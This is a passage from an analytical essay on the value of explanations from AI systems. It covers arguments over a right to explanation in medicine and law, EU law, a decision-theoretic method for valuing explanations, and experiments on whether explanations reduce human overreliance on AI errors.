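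None of these objections applies to the view that explanation is good in itself. Karlan and Kugelberg ask whether something else would secure the same goods, and Colaner can answer that explanation is one of those goods. But he would still have to show that it is important enough to justify a right to it. The dying patient's claim to an explanation may justify half an hour of a physician's time, but it would hardly justify a less accurate system for allocating kidneys, because other patients would die so that he could have one.

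### What carries over to the physician

All these arguments concern affected persons. A physician who receives a sepsis warning is in a different position, because the warning is not a decision about her own life and she is free to reject it. If her hospital used AI to decide whether to dismiss her, as Washington did with its teachers, Vredenburgh's argument would apply to her, but she would then be an affected person.

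A physician who uses AI has duties to patients, who can claim to be owed reasons. The philosopher Chan (2023), quoted by Buijsman, argues that physicians must be able to explain a diagnosis or proposed treatment to respect a patient's dignity and autonomy. In *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine*, Herzog (2022) likewise finds some of the ethical value of explanations in direct contact between patient and physician. If the patient has a claim to reasons and the physician must provide them, she needs those reasons even when the AI is right.

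In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that people who make decisions about others owe them consideration, which includes duties about how they form beliefs as well as how they act, and that relying on an opaque system sometimes violates these duties. A caseworker who stops a family's benefits because of a score may not have considered the family at all. This argument fits professional work better than the argument from autonomy, because the caseworker can fail in the duty even if the family never asks for an explanation.

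Brand, writing alone for Télécom Paris, connects explanation to responsibility. An explanation lets a professional justify what she does. Being able to justify it helps make her responsible, and her responsibility keeps the AI under meaningful human control. He calls explanation an "instrumental means" to this control, though a necessary one.

These arguments are weakest where they move from the reasons a patient needs to the reasons behind the model's output. A physician who prescribes antibiotics can tell her patient that he has a fever, low blood pressure and a high lactate level, that together these suggest sepsis, and that waiting would be dangerous. These reasons justify the treatment even if the model reached its warning in some other way. Even a perfect account of how a model reached its output may not justify acting on it. The pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low risk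 because patients with asthma had rarely died. A physician who repeated this to a patient would have explained the output truthfully but given him a bad reason to go home.

Buijsman concludes that what matters is whether someone can explain the decision, and that an opaque system may support a decision that a person can explain without mentioning the system. A physician can do this when she finds sufficient reasons of her own, but not when her reason is the model's output. For example, if the patient looks well and only the model's output indicates otherwise, she can tell him only that the system gave a warning.

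### An AI that never errs

Suppose a sepsis model has never been wrong and never will be, and the physician knows this. The model predicts that a patient who looks well will develop sepsis tomorrow unless he gets antibiotics today. When he asks why he needs them, the physician says that the model predicts sepsis and that its predictions are always correct.

This seems a good answer. Patients accept similar ones about pregnancy tests and biopsies, and few ask how the tests work. The patient knows what will happen to him with and without the drug, and he can accept or refuse it. He and the physician may be curious about how the system reached its prediction, but she doesn't seem to have failed in her duty to him. Professional responsibility therefore doesn't always require an explanation of the output. With a fallible system, she would want an explanation mainly because it might help her judge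 whether this warning was true.

The answer is less satisfactory if the system recommends a treatment without describing the consequences. Suppose it recommends surgery to a man with prostate cancer. Surgery and radiotherapy carry different risks of incontinence and impotence, and only he can say how much these matter to him. Even if the system has correctly predicted what he would choose on reflection, he has a claim to make the choice himself. For that he needs to know what each treatment would probably do to him, but he still doesn't need to know how the system arrived at its recommendation.

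If a system always identified the just sentence, a judge could read out "four years" and add only that the system is never wrong. The sentence would be just, and the defendant would have nothing to gain from an appeal, but most lawyers would think the judge had left out part of her job. A sentence condemns a person for what he did, and she can't condemn him for it without saying what it was and why it deserves four years.

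This is the best case for explanation as more than a means, but it supports the component view rather than the view that explanation is an end in itself. It also concerns the justification of the sentence. If the system is always right, there are good reasons for a four-year sentence, and the judge could give them if she found them in the law and the facts. It would not matter to the defendant whether the system used the same reasons, and it would matter to the judge only if she couldn't find them without its help.

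Nobody has an infallible AI system, and no track record could prove that a real one would never fail. But imagining one helps separate two demands that usually come together. If errors were impossible, most of the reason to demand an account of how the model works would disappear. Professionals would still need to justify their actions to other people in some kinds of work, such as sentencing, and could do so more easily in others.

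### What people choose when explanation costs accuracy

Van der Veer and colleagues reported in 2021 on two citizens' juries in Britain. Each jury's 18 members met for five days to hear evidence and discuss it before voting. The jurors chose among three AI systems in two medical and two non-medical situations. The systems ranged from a less accurate one that gave full explanations to a highly accurate one that gave none.

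In the medical situations, the jurors preferred accuracy. In the other situations, they gave explanation as much weight or more. Those who favoured explanation said it would help people learn and improve their prospects, and would make it easier to find and correct bias. These are reasons to value explanation as a means. They may also explain why the jurors judged medicine differently. A job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, while a patient having a stroke mainly needs the correct diagnosis.

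Two juries with 36 members can't represent the British public, though their members had more time to think than people who answer a survey. Nussberger and colleagues' 2022 research had 2,475 participants across seven studies. People valued interpretable AI whether it made the decision or only advised, and at different levels of accuracy. They valued interpretability more when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they prioritized accuracy in those same conditions.

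These results fit together if people care about both accuracy and explanation and regard errors as worse when more is at stake. They count against the claim that the public thinks medical AI must provide explanations however much accuracy is lost. They don't show that explanation is only a means, since someone can value friendship for its own sake and still miss a friend's wedding to have an urgent operation. A majority preference for explanation wouldn't have shown that it is valuable in itself either, since a majority can want something for mistaken reasons.

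The participants were also answering as possible patients, applicants or citizens, and a physician who has to defend her decisions might choose differently. The researchers also told the participants that explanation would mean lower accuracy, which may not be true. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between the two, and Caruana's readable pneumonia model did slightly better than the opaque ones.

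People may want reasons for a decision even when it goes against them. Selbst and Barocas cite research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people care so much about fair procedure that they may accept an unfavourable result more readily if they think they were treated properly. This could mean that they value respectful treatment for its own sake. It also gives institutions a motive to offer explanations that calm people without informing them.

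### What European law wants explanation to do

The EU's AI Act treats users and affected persons separately. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover matters such as accuracy and known risks. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", so Article 13 doesn't require every system to provide such information.

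Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system. They should understand what it can and cannot do, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and be able to disregard or override its output. Its stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Both articles therefore treat transparency for users as a means, much as Zhang and Hußmann do, although the law combines it with the supervisory role that they distrust.

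Vaassen complained that the Commission's original proposal required transparency only towards users, not the people affected. Article 86 of the final Act partly addresses this complaint. When an organisation uses a high-risk system to help make a significant decision about someone, that person may ask for an explanation if she thinks the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain, clearly and meaningfully, the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. According to the Act's preamble, the explanation should give her a basis for exercising her rights.

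Article 86 covers only uses listed in one of the Act's annexes, such as credit scoring, recruitment and emergency triage. Most diagnostic software that counts as high-risk does so as a medical device, which is a separate category. A European patient whose physician followed a sepsis warning may therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86, although someone whose bank refused them a loan has that right.

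The duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a separate section on remedies, but it depends on the Act's classification of systems as high-risk, so people may find it hard to use before those duties apply.

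The GDPR already applies, though lawyers have argued for years about whether it contains a right to explanation. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), a law journal article with the same title as Vredenburgh's, argues that the GDPR gives people information about automated decisions but no substantive right to a detailed explanation. The EU Court of Justice took a more generous view in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy.

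The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't understand them. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency believes the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to the authority or court, which will weigh the agency's interests against hers.

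In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) make a similar distinction for public services. They object to technical disclosures that citizens can't understand or act on, and want transparency to help them do both. The Court also tied the explanation to actions the woman could take under the GDPR, which gave her the right to express her point of view and contest an automated decision.

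Those rights apply to decisions based solely on automated processing. Vaassen warned that an organisation might escape its obligations by involving a person only slightly. Article 86 of the AI Act is wider, since it also covers decisions a person makes based on an AI system's output. Neither law requires people to prove that a decision was wrong before asking for the reasons, so even an applicant the agency scored correctly can ask for them.

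## How to measure what an explanation is worth as a means

A hospital that buys an explanation tool to improve its physicians' decisions needs to know how much better those decisions become. Researchers often instead measure things like how faithfully an explanation matches the model or whether people say they understand it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose valuing an explanation only by how much it can improve decisions. Their method, which they have since revised, comes from decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. It applies equally to confidence figures, so researchers can use it to compare them with explanations, which Zhang and Hußmann regard as an alternative.

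### Actions, states, utilities and signals

To apply the method, researchers describe a decision in four parts:

- The actions are the options open to the user, such as doing a biopsy or not.
- The states are the possible facts that she doesn't know when she chooses, such as whether the patient has the disease.
- The utility is a score for each combination of action and state.
- The signal is what she sees before she chooses, such as a scan, the AI's prediction and perhaps an explanation.

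The researchers also need to know how often each state occurs with each signal. They estimate this from past cases whose true state they know.

In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it doesn't. Skipping the biopsy has a fixed score in between, which they set at 0.5 for their demonstration. At 0.5, a biopsy gains as much for an ill patient as it loses for a healthy one, so the physician should do one whenever disease is more likely than not.

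The value of a signal is the best expected utility with it minus the best expected utility without it:

value of *V* = *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅),

where *R*(∅) = maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*)] and *R*(*V*) = Eᵥ[maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *v*]].

Here *a* is an action, *s* a state, *u* the utility and *v* what the user sees. The signal lets her choose the best action for each possible *v* instead of having to treat all patients alike, and *R*(*V*) is the average result of those choices.

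### A necklace on the scan

Suppose 1,000 patients have a scan and 400 of them are ill. The average score is 0.40 if physicians biopsy everyone and 0.50 if they biopsy no one, so biopsying no one is the best fixed policy. An AI system flags half the scans as showing disease. Some flagged scans have a visible artefact, such as the shadow of a necklace, which the AI tends to mistake for disease.

| Patients | Number | Ill |
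| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, no artefact | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Flagged, with artefact | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Not flagged | 500 | 50 (10%) |

A physician who does a biopsy on all 500 flagged patients finds disease in 350 of them, which earns 350 points. The 500 patients without a biopsy earn half a point each, or 250 points, so the average is 0.60 per patient. If she also notices the artefacts in 100 of the flagged cases, she can skip those biopsies. The remaining 400 biopsies then earn 320 points and the other 600 patients earn 300, for an average of 0.62.

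An explanation that pointed to the necklace would therefore be worth 0.02 to a physician who had missed it, if she used it well, and nothing to one who had seen it. A right decision always scores half a point more than a wrong one with these utilities, so a gain of 0.02 means four more right decisions per 100 patients. Of the 100 patients who avoid a biopsy, 70 are healthy, but the other 30 are ill and go undiagnosed.

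A confidence figure that took the artefact into account would serve the same purpose as an explanation. If the screen showed 80% for flagged scans without an artefact and 30% for those with one, the physician could reach 0.62 without noticing the artefact in any of them. But calibration alone would not be enough. A system that showed 70% for every flagged scan would be perfectly calibrated, since 70% of flagged patients are ill, but the figure would add no information to the flag. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that an uncertainty estimate can do well on calibration error and other standard measures without being much use for decisions.

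The confidence figure works only if the developers' method picks up the effect of artefacts. The explanation relies on the physician to realise that a necklace is not a tumour, which most physicians would do even if the developers had never thought of necklaces.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1 concerns explanations computed only from a case's features and the AI's prediction, as SHAP and LIME explanations are. Such an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. This reasoner knows how often every combination of features goes with disease and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. If *X* stands for the features, *Ŷ* for the prediction and *Z* for the explanation, then

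*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*).

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. Its basic idea is that an ideal reasoner with the scan and the prediction could work out the explanation for herself, so being given it can't raise her best score. It can't lower that score either, because she can ignore it.

The proposition applies to predictions and confidence figures as well as explanations. An ideal reasoner who has the scan doesn't need anything the model computes from it. The proposition therefore gives no reason to prefer confidence figures to explanations. Both can help only people who don't extract all the information from what they see, which includes every physician.

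The proposition also assumes that the user has all the information the model used. A physician may get a sepsis alert on her phone before she has opened the patient's chart. If the alert includes a high lactate level, she learns a new fact about the patient, which would help even an ideal reasoner.

### Whom an explanation can help

Some people miss some of the information in the features, like the physician who overlooked the necklace, and an explanation can draw their attention to it. Others judge the probabilities well but choose badly, perhaps because they are short of time. Guo and colleagues suggest that these people could use an explanation to check the AI's prediction, and give it more weight if the AI relied on features they also consider important.

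This check is only as good as the user's own knowledge. A physician who wrongly believes a certain shadow indicates disease will trust the AI more when it makes the same mistake. Someone who knows nothing about how the features relate to the disease can't use a feature list to judge the prediction. She would need direct information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

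In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the paper, Jessica Hullman counts such a probability as a form of explanation and finds it ironic that researchers often exclude it from explainable AI. Her definition is broader than the usual one, and it highlights that probabilities and conventional explanations are both signals that may give a user information about the patient. They differ in how much expertise the user needs, since a novice could act on a reliable figure of 30%, while a list of features might help only an expert.

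### Three values

Guo and colleagues propose three measurements, two of which researchers can make before they show anyone an explanation.

The theoretic value is *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅), the most anyone could gain by using the features perfectly. In the biopsy example it is 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12, assuming the scans contain no further useful information. It is the same for every explanation because it depends only on the decision. Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that researchers should test their explanations on a different task if this value is small. Otherwise they might blame an explanation for failing to improve decisions that nothing in the features could have improved.

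The human-complementary value is the part of this gain that people's decisions don't already capture. If *A*ᴴ stands for those decisions, it is

*R*(*A*ᴴ, *X*) − *R*(*A*ᴴ).

For a physician who always follows the flag, it is 0.62 − 0.60 = 0.02. For one who already allows for artefacts, it is zero. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) contains a similar argument about AI advice, that its value usually depends on what it adds to the person's own information. Guo and colleagues' house-pricing example shows how much difference this can make. An ideal reasoner who learned a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material could reduce the average error by 24.2 percentage points. If the reasoner already had a person's estimate of the price, the reduction was only 9 points. (The estimates came from a formula standing in for people.)

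The behavioural value of an explanation is the average score, in an experiment, of people who receive it minus the average score of people who don't. It can be negative. Suppose the explanation leads physicians to skip the biopsy for 50 of the 100 patients with artefacts, which gains 10 points. It also makes them more suspicious of the AI, so they skip the biopsy for 40 of the 400 flagged patients without artefacts, which loses 12. The decisions are then slightly worse overall, by 2 points, even though the explanation drew attention to a real fault.

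The behavioural value can also exceed the theoretic value, because people sometimes do worse than the best fixed policy. A physician who biopsies every patient scores 0.40. If an explanation led her to use the scans perfectly, she would gain 0.22, more than the theoretic value of 0.12. But she could gain 0.10 of that without an explanation if someone told her that most of these patients are healthy and that she should not do a biopsy unless a scan gives her a reason.

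### Chest radiographs

Guo and colleagues tried the method on cardiac dysfunction, using chest radiographs and hospital records from two public datasets, MIMIC-CXR and MIMIC-IV. They identified the disease from two blood tests. With the biopsy utilities, the theoretic value was about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the baseline score. With these utilities, 0.12 means 24 more right decisions per 100 patients than the best fixed policy, so an explanation could have helped with many decisions. The percentage is less meaningful, because adding one point to the score of every outcome would reduce it to about 8% without changing any decision.

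They then calculated how much an ideal reasoner could learn from each of four kinds of explanation without seeing the radiograph. Two kinds showed a similar case, one with the same prediction and the other with a different one. The reasoner could learn more about the patient from these than from the other two, SHAP and LIME. All four fell far short of 0.12, so a physician would still need to get most of the information from the radiograph. This ranking may not match how useful the explanations are in practice. For example, a marker pointing to a necklace may be all a physician needs when she can see the radiograph, even though it would be of little use without it.

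These values are hard to estimate because no two radiographs are identical, so a reasoner who had memorised the records would recognise each one and seem never to make a mistake. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues grouped similar cases and checked the results on cases they had held back. Their ideal reasoner knows only which group a radiograph belongs to, and they acknowledge that a radiologist, who sees the whole image, might do better than this supposed maximum.

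No physician made a biopsy decision in this demonstration. Guo and colleagues generated the human decisions by applying a rule-based classifier to eight kinds of finding in the radiologists' written reports, such as an enlarged heart. A physician also would not normally need an invasive procedure to find a disease that blood tests had already revealed. The demonstration shows how to do the calculation, but it provides little evidence about whether explanations would help in a hospital.

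*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared five image models with radiologists' reports, using similar radiographs. Each model contained information about heart disease that the reports lacked, and the reports contained information that the models lacked. Radiologists and AI could therefore gain from each other, though this doesn't show that an explanation would convey the information.

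### Pointing out what people missed

Guo, Wu and colleagues also tried to design an explanation around the human-complementary value. They adapted SHAP to also highlight the features through which the prediction adds most to what people already know. If most physicians already allow for a patient's age but overlook artefacts, the adapted explanation would highlight an artefact even if age affected the prediction more.

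The researchers tested it on 421 Americans, who guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, and then revised their guesses with the help of AI. Participants saw six features of each house. The researchers had disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One AI model used all six features and the other used only the four that participants could understand. The two models were about equally accurate, because the researchers had added noise to the first model's data.

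With the six-feature model, participants who saw no explanation reduced their average error by 5.96 percentage points. Those who saw ordinary SHAP values reduced it by 5.88, so the ordinary explanation made no clear difference. Those who also saw highlights pointing out what people had missed reduced it by 6.94, a gain of about one point. With the four-feature model, the highlights did not help. Participants who saw them reduced their error by 5.31 points, less than the average of 5.96 for everyone who used that model.

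This is modest evidence that an explanation works better when it tells people something they don't know. The researchers gave the first model information the participants lacked, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept. None of the participants had professional knowledge to compare with the highlights. The experiment didn't include a confidence figure, so it didn't test whether one would have improved the guesses as much.

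The same kind of analysis can show where people fail to use an AI's help. Guo, Wu and colleagues applied it to an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or fake. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. Judgements made with the AI's help contained only about 30%, so people left much of the AI's information unused. Information about flickering faces could also have added more to people's judgements than to the AI's predictions. A designer could therefore choose to point out flickering rather than everything that influenced the AI.

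### What participants need to know

Many experiments have found that an explanation has no effect, but researchers still need to work out why. Hullman (2024), in *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making*, argues that many experiments are uninformative because the researchers define the decision too loosely. She thinks participants should at least know the possible actions and states, how the researchers will score their choices, and how common each state is.

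Suppose researchers tell physicians to find as many cases of disease as possible but later score their decisions with the biopsy utilities. A physician understands from the explanation that the necklace makes disease less likely, but does the biopsy anyway because 30% of such patients are ill. The researchers would conclude that she had failed to use the explanation, although she had understood it and followed their instructions.

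Counts of overreliance and underreliance can also mislead because a sensible decision may still turn out badly, as Hullman points out on her blog. In the biopsy example, among the patients the AI flagged, a physician who uses the artefact perfectly still does 80 biopsies on healthy patients and skips 30 on ill ones. The usual count would include these as 80 cases of overreliance and 30 of underreliance. Guo and colleagues' method compares her average score with the best anyone could have achieved with the same information, and the two are equal.

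### A known truth and an agreed utility

The method requires researchers to know the true state in their test cases, and hospital records don't always contain it. The pneumonia records, for example, could not show whether patients with asthma would have survived at home, and an ideal reasoner who learned from those records would send them home. Suppose an explanation showed that the model treats asthma as a sign of safety, and physicians therefore admitted these patients. If researchers scored the decisions by the recorded deaths, they would conclude that the explanation had made the decisions worse.

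Guo and colleagues acknowledge that past data may be a poor guide to some decisions, such as whether to invest in a start-up that hopes to disrupt its industry. They also accept that the right utility may be unclear, since doctors regard a missed diagnosis as worse in some patients than in others. The choice can determine whether an explanation has any value. In the biopsy example, changing only the score for doing no biopsy has this effect:

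| Score for no biopsy | Best fixed policy | Best use of the flag | Best use of flag and artefact | Value of learning about the artefact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

If a disease is serious and the biopsy fairly harmless, a physician might do the biopsy whenever the chance of disease is above a threshold of 0.2. Patients with an artefact have a 30% chance of disease, so they should have the biopsy too, and learning about the artefact changes nothing. At a threshold of 0.9, the biopsy is so dangerous that nobody should have one. Knowing about the artefact matters most at a threshold of 0.7, where the flag is useless without that knowledge.

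When people disagree about the utility, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for a range of utilities and reporting the lowest value. If one signal is at least as good as another across the whole range, researchers can prefer it without settling the disagreement. But the lowest value is a very strict standard. If doing no biopsy scored only 0.05, every patient in the example should have one, since even those the AI did not flag have a 10% chance of disease. At that utility, the scan, the AI and the explanation would all be worthless, so a hospital that went by the lowest value would conclude that none of them was useful.

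A utility function may also omit something the user cares about. A reader commenting on Hullman's post imagines an AI counsellor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the counsellor explains that the department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation. Researchers who scored her decision by the chance of regret would say the explanation had harmed her, but she might think she had learned from it what was at stake. Hullman agrees that a fuller theory should account for cases like this.

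Lim and colleagues hope that physicians will learn from explanations and use what they learn with later patients. The calculation would also leave out this benefit, because it covers one decision at a time. Researchers could include it by following each physician over many cases, though the experiment would take much longer.

Guo and colleagues assume that explanations are means, so their results can't refute Colaner's view that explanations are also valuable in themselves. Their calculation gives no value to the dying patient's claim to be told why someone else received the kidney, because no decision depends on the explanation. A hospital could add a score for telling him, but it would first have to decide how much telling him was worth.

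## Whether explanations help users notice the AI's errors

Researchers usually test explanations by giving one group of people an AI's answers and another group the same answers with explanations. Most of the experiments date from before 2025 and used simple classifiers or simulated AI, so they are out of date on what AI can do, but less so on how people respond to explanations.

### How the experiments measure reliance

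Participants judge a series of cases, such as whether an online review is positive or negative. Before answering, they all see the AI's answer, and some also see an explanation. The researchers know the right answers and make sure the AI gets some cases wrong. They measure overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that a participant accepts, so someone who accepts three of six has an overreliance of 50%. This figure is hard to interpret with only two possible answers, because someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would also agree with about half of its mistakes.

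Participants' accuracy can also be a misleading measure when the AI is much more accurate than they are. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, cite an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. Here, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes.

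Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) share Hullman's objection that such counts penalise sensible decisions that turn out badly. Someone who is right 60% of the time and feels unsure is wise to follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even in the rare case where it errs. If two loan applications are identical on paper but only one borrower repays, the loan officer can satisfy the measure only by following the AI's prediction on one and rejecting it on the other.

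Fok and Weld propose calling reliance appropriate when the user follows the AI wherever she should expect it to do better than she would. This definition is better but harder to apply, since researchers would need to know what each participant could reasonably expect. In his dissertation, Zhang accepts their criticism of the usual measure but keeps it because of this difficulty. He chose tasks with definite answers to limit the problem.

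Users can rely on an AI perfectly, by the usual measure, and still make poor decisions. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that identifies only 10% of images correctly but whose explanations always let users tell when it is right. Users take the AI's answer when it is correct and otherwise use their own. A user who gets 80% of images right alone then reaches 82%, and one who gets 50% right alone reaches 55%. The example also shows that a very inaccurate AI can slightly help people who can recognise its errors.

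### Persuasive explanations

Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that participants couldn't do well just by agreeing with it. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for Amazon book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. Participants who had an AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that most influenced the AI.

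Working with the AI improved people's accuracy. On beer reviews, accuracy was 82% for people alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and law questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

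The way the researchers prepared the law questions suggests why. They took explanations of the right answers from a test-preparation book and wrote an argument for each wrong answer in the same style and at the same length. So when the AI chose a wrong answer, participants read a competent case for it. A better-written case would presumably have misled more of them.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged one, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly by themselves, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed some obvious mistakes early on and trusted the AI less afterwards. If so, the explanations did no harm because participants hardly needed the AI.

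People also liked explanations more than they benefited from them. On the law questions, 63% of participants found the AI helpful when it explained its answer and, if unsure, also argued for its second choice, compared with 45% when it gave only an answer and its confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate. A hospital that chose its software by asking physicians what they found helpful could easily pay for explanations that didn't improve accuracy.

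### A model that anyone can read

Highlighted words are an approximate explanation of a model nobody can read, and Rudin rejects explanations of this kind. She proposes using a model simple enough to read instead. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested such a model in four experiments with 3,800 participants.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Most had the help of a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. For example, it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants could see these amounts, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions made the same predictions for the apartments in the main comparisons. So the people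 who had the model differed only in how much they knew about where its predictions came from.

People who could see the two-feature model understood it best, as measured by how well they guessed its predictions. But they didn't follow it more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature model, even though on ordinary apartments everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model's predictions.

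The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it didn't account for the small number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the model's workings corrected this price less than those who couldn't. The same thing happened when 750 new people did the task with prices scaled down to those of an average American home.

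In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and for them the readable model was no longer clearly harmful. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that people probably overlooked the strange layout because they were busy with the model's numbers.

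The participants were members of the public paid a dollar or two, and the three-bathroom apartment was invented, so it had no true price. An estate agent would probably have noticed the problem at once. Still, it is hard to imagine a more readable model. Anyone who thought about the $350,000 figure could have worked out that the third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment isn't worth that much.

Before the experiment, the researchers looked at the model and saw that it put too much value on extra bathrooms. They used this flaw to design the unusual apartments, and they remark that this would have been harder with a black box. Participants who read the model while estimating a price did not notice the flaw. In the asthma case, too, people found the dangerous rule by studying the model before anyone used it. A physician on a ward is more often in the position of the participants, who had to judge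 the model while making a decision.

### Mazes and biographies

Perhaps people don't check explanations because checking takes as much work as doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as unaided people in a pilot study. For some participants, it also drew a line from the start to the exit it suggested. When the AI was wrong, this line passed through a wall.

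In small and medium-sized mazes, the line made no clear difference. In the largest, with 50 squares on each side, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong answers. An analysis the researchers had not planned suggests that these people also made more correct decisions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues then varied how much effort it took to check the AI's answer. Some participants got the path in words ("left, up, right") instead of a line. This described the same route but helped no more than having no explanation. In the version that was easiest to check, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

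These results count against the view that people simply believe a machine that gives reasons. People seem to check when checking is easy or worthwhile. The mazes are artificial, though, and the experimenters made sure that every wrong answer came with an explanation that showed the mistake, so participants never saw a convincing path to the wrong exit.

Zhang and his colleagues found what looks like the opposite when they had 200 people read short biographies and decide, with an AI's help, each person's profession. They measured a biography's difficulty by how much the participants disagreed about it. Explanations showing which features had influenced the AI reduced overreliance on the AI for easy biographies, but they helped less as the biographies became harder, and on the hardest they tended to make overreliance worse. In a second experiment, with 34 people and an image recognition task,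 the researchers used brain activity to measure how hard each decision was. Explanations had no significant effect, but people again relied on the AI less appropriately when a decision was hard.

So explanations helped with hard mazes but not with hard biographies. A big maze takes a long time to solve, but anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall. A biography is hard when the text doesn't settle what the person's job is. If a woman has published articles on contract law and lectures on Thursdays, she could be a professor or a practising lawyer. An AI that answers "professor" and highlights "lectures" is pointing to a word the reader has already seen and found inconclusive. The title of Zhang and his co-authors' paper, *You can only verify when you know the answer*, is true of biographies but not of mazes.

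People may accept more of an AI's mistakes with practice. Zhang also reports an experiment in which 47 people judged 50 biographies, either in one sitting or in ten sessions of five with at least an hour between them. He suspected that so many experiments found overreliance because their sessions were long and tiring. But in both groups, people agreed with the AI more, accepted more of its mistakes and decided faster as they went on. This fits the argument that people become passive supervisors, and suggests that short breaks don't prevent it. The study was small, and the effect may depend on how good the AI is.

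### Explanations that work as proof

Fok and Weld propose that an explanation helps people make better decisions with an AI to the extent that it lets them check whether the answer is correct. This condition fits most of these results. Fok and Weld compare it with a well-known class of problems in computer science whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Finding such a colouring may take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but checking one only requires looking at each line once. The path through the maze is similarly easy to check, but highlighted words in a review don't give readers an easy way to check the AI's answer.

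They tested the idea against 29 tasks from earlier experiments. To meet their demanding standard, people working with the AI had to do better than either the people or the AI alone.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Did people with the AI beat both people and AI alone? | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but also without explanations | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The five successes include mazes, trivia questions and questions that participants could check against a Wikipedia passage. The perfect fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public. They also say that verification is a matter of degree, so a defender of the theory could attribute any failure to an explanation that did not make checking easy enough. The maze experiments are better evidence, because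 Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted in advance that an explanation that was harder to check would increase overreliance, and it did.

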